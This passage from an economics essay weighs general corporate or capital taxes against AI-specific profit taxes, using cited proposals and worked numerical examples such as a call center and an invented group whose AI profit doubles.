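If the robust measures can't separate profit caused by AI from other profit, a government could instead raise its general taxes on profit or capital. Gordon and Patel favor something like this, and revenue estimates support their view. One extra percentage point on the 21% US corporate tax rate would raise about $19 billion in 2026, if the expected $404 billion of receipts rose in proportion to the rate. Amodei's 3% levy would raise about $3.2 billion a year from Anthropic and OpenAI together, at their third-quarter revenue.

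A general tax also covers companies that use AI. It would take part of the call center's $3 million gain regardless of how the call center made it, and a company couldn't reduce its bill by renaming its software. If AI raised profits across the economy, tax receipts would rise too.

A general tax would fall partly on the normal return and so discourage some investment. Weinzierl replies that taxes also help people accept the economic system as legitimate, and that this benefit may be far greater than the lost investment. He expects countries to be even more willing to tax capital if AI makes capital owners much richer.

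But a general profit tax can still fail. In the test, a single royalty cut the home-country profit base by 40%. Companies can also deduct the cost of equipment immediately, and AI labs may report losses for years. Raising the tax rate increases the reward for all three. Microeconomic Insights points out that the usual advice against taxing business turnover rests on a theorem that assumes perfect enforcement, and the Pakistani evidence shows how much that assumption can matter.

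A general tax would also charge companies that AI hasn't helped, such as the soft-drink company. Its owners could fairly object to funding something called an AI dividend.

Supporters of AI-specific taxes often have aims besides raising money. Ramzanali wants taxes that could make data centers bear the costs they impose on their neighbors, discourage layoffs and speculative investment, and check the power of AI companies. Polcz and Bearer-Friend want to secure "the public's standing as a co-owner of AI". Korinek and Lockwood cite research by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz which finds that, when redistribution is costly, a tax on machines that replace workers can steer inventors toward technology that makes workers more productive. This would stop working if human labor lost most of its value.

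A general profit tax would do none of these things, but a government could do them all without measuring the profit AI causes. It could charge data centers for water and electricity, count layoffs, or take shares in companies. These arguments support taxes that single out AI more than they support measuring that profit.

The remaining argument for an AI-specific profit measure is that a general tax wouldn't closely track AI's gains. Suppose the invented group's AI profit doubled from $12 billion to $24 billion while the rest of its profit fell from $13 billion to $1 billion. A 25% levy on AI profit would rise from $3 billion to $6 billion, while a 12% levy on all profit would stay at $3 billion. But if AI had only replaced software that the group used to sell, the extra AI profit would have added nothing to total profit, and the general tax would be more accurate.
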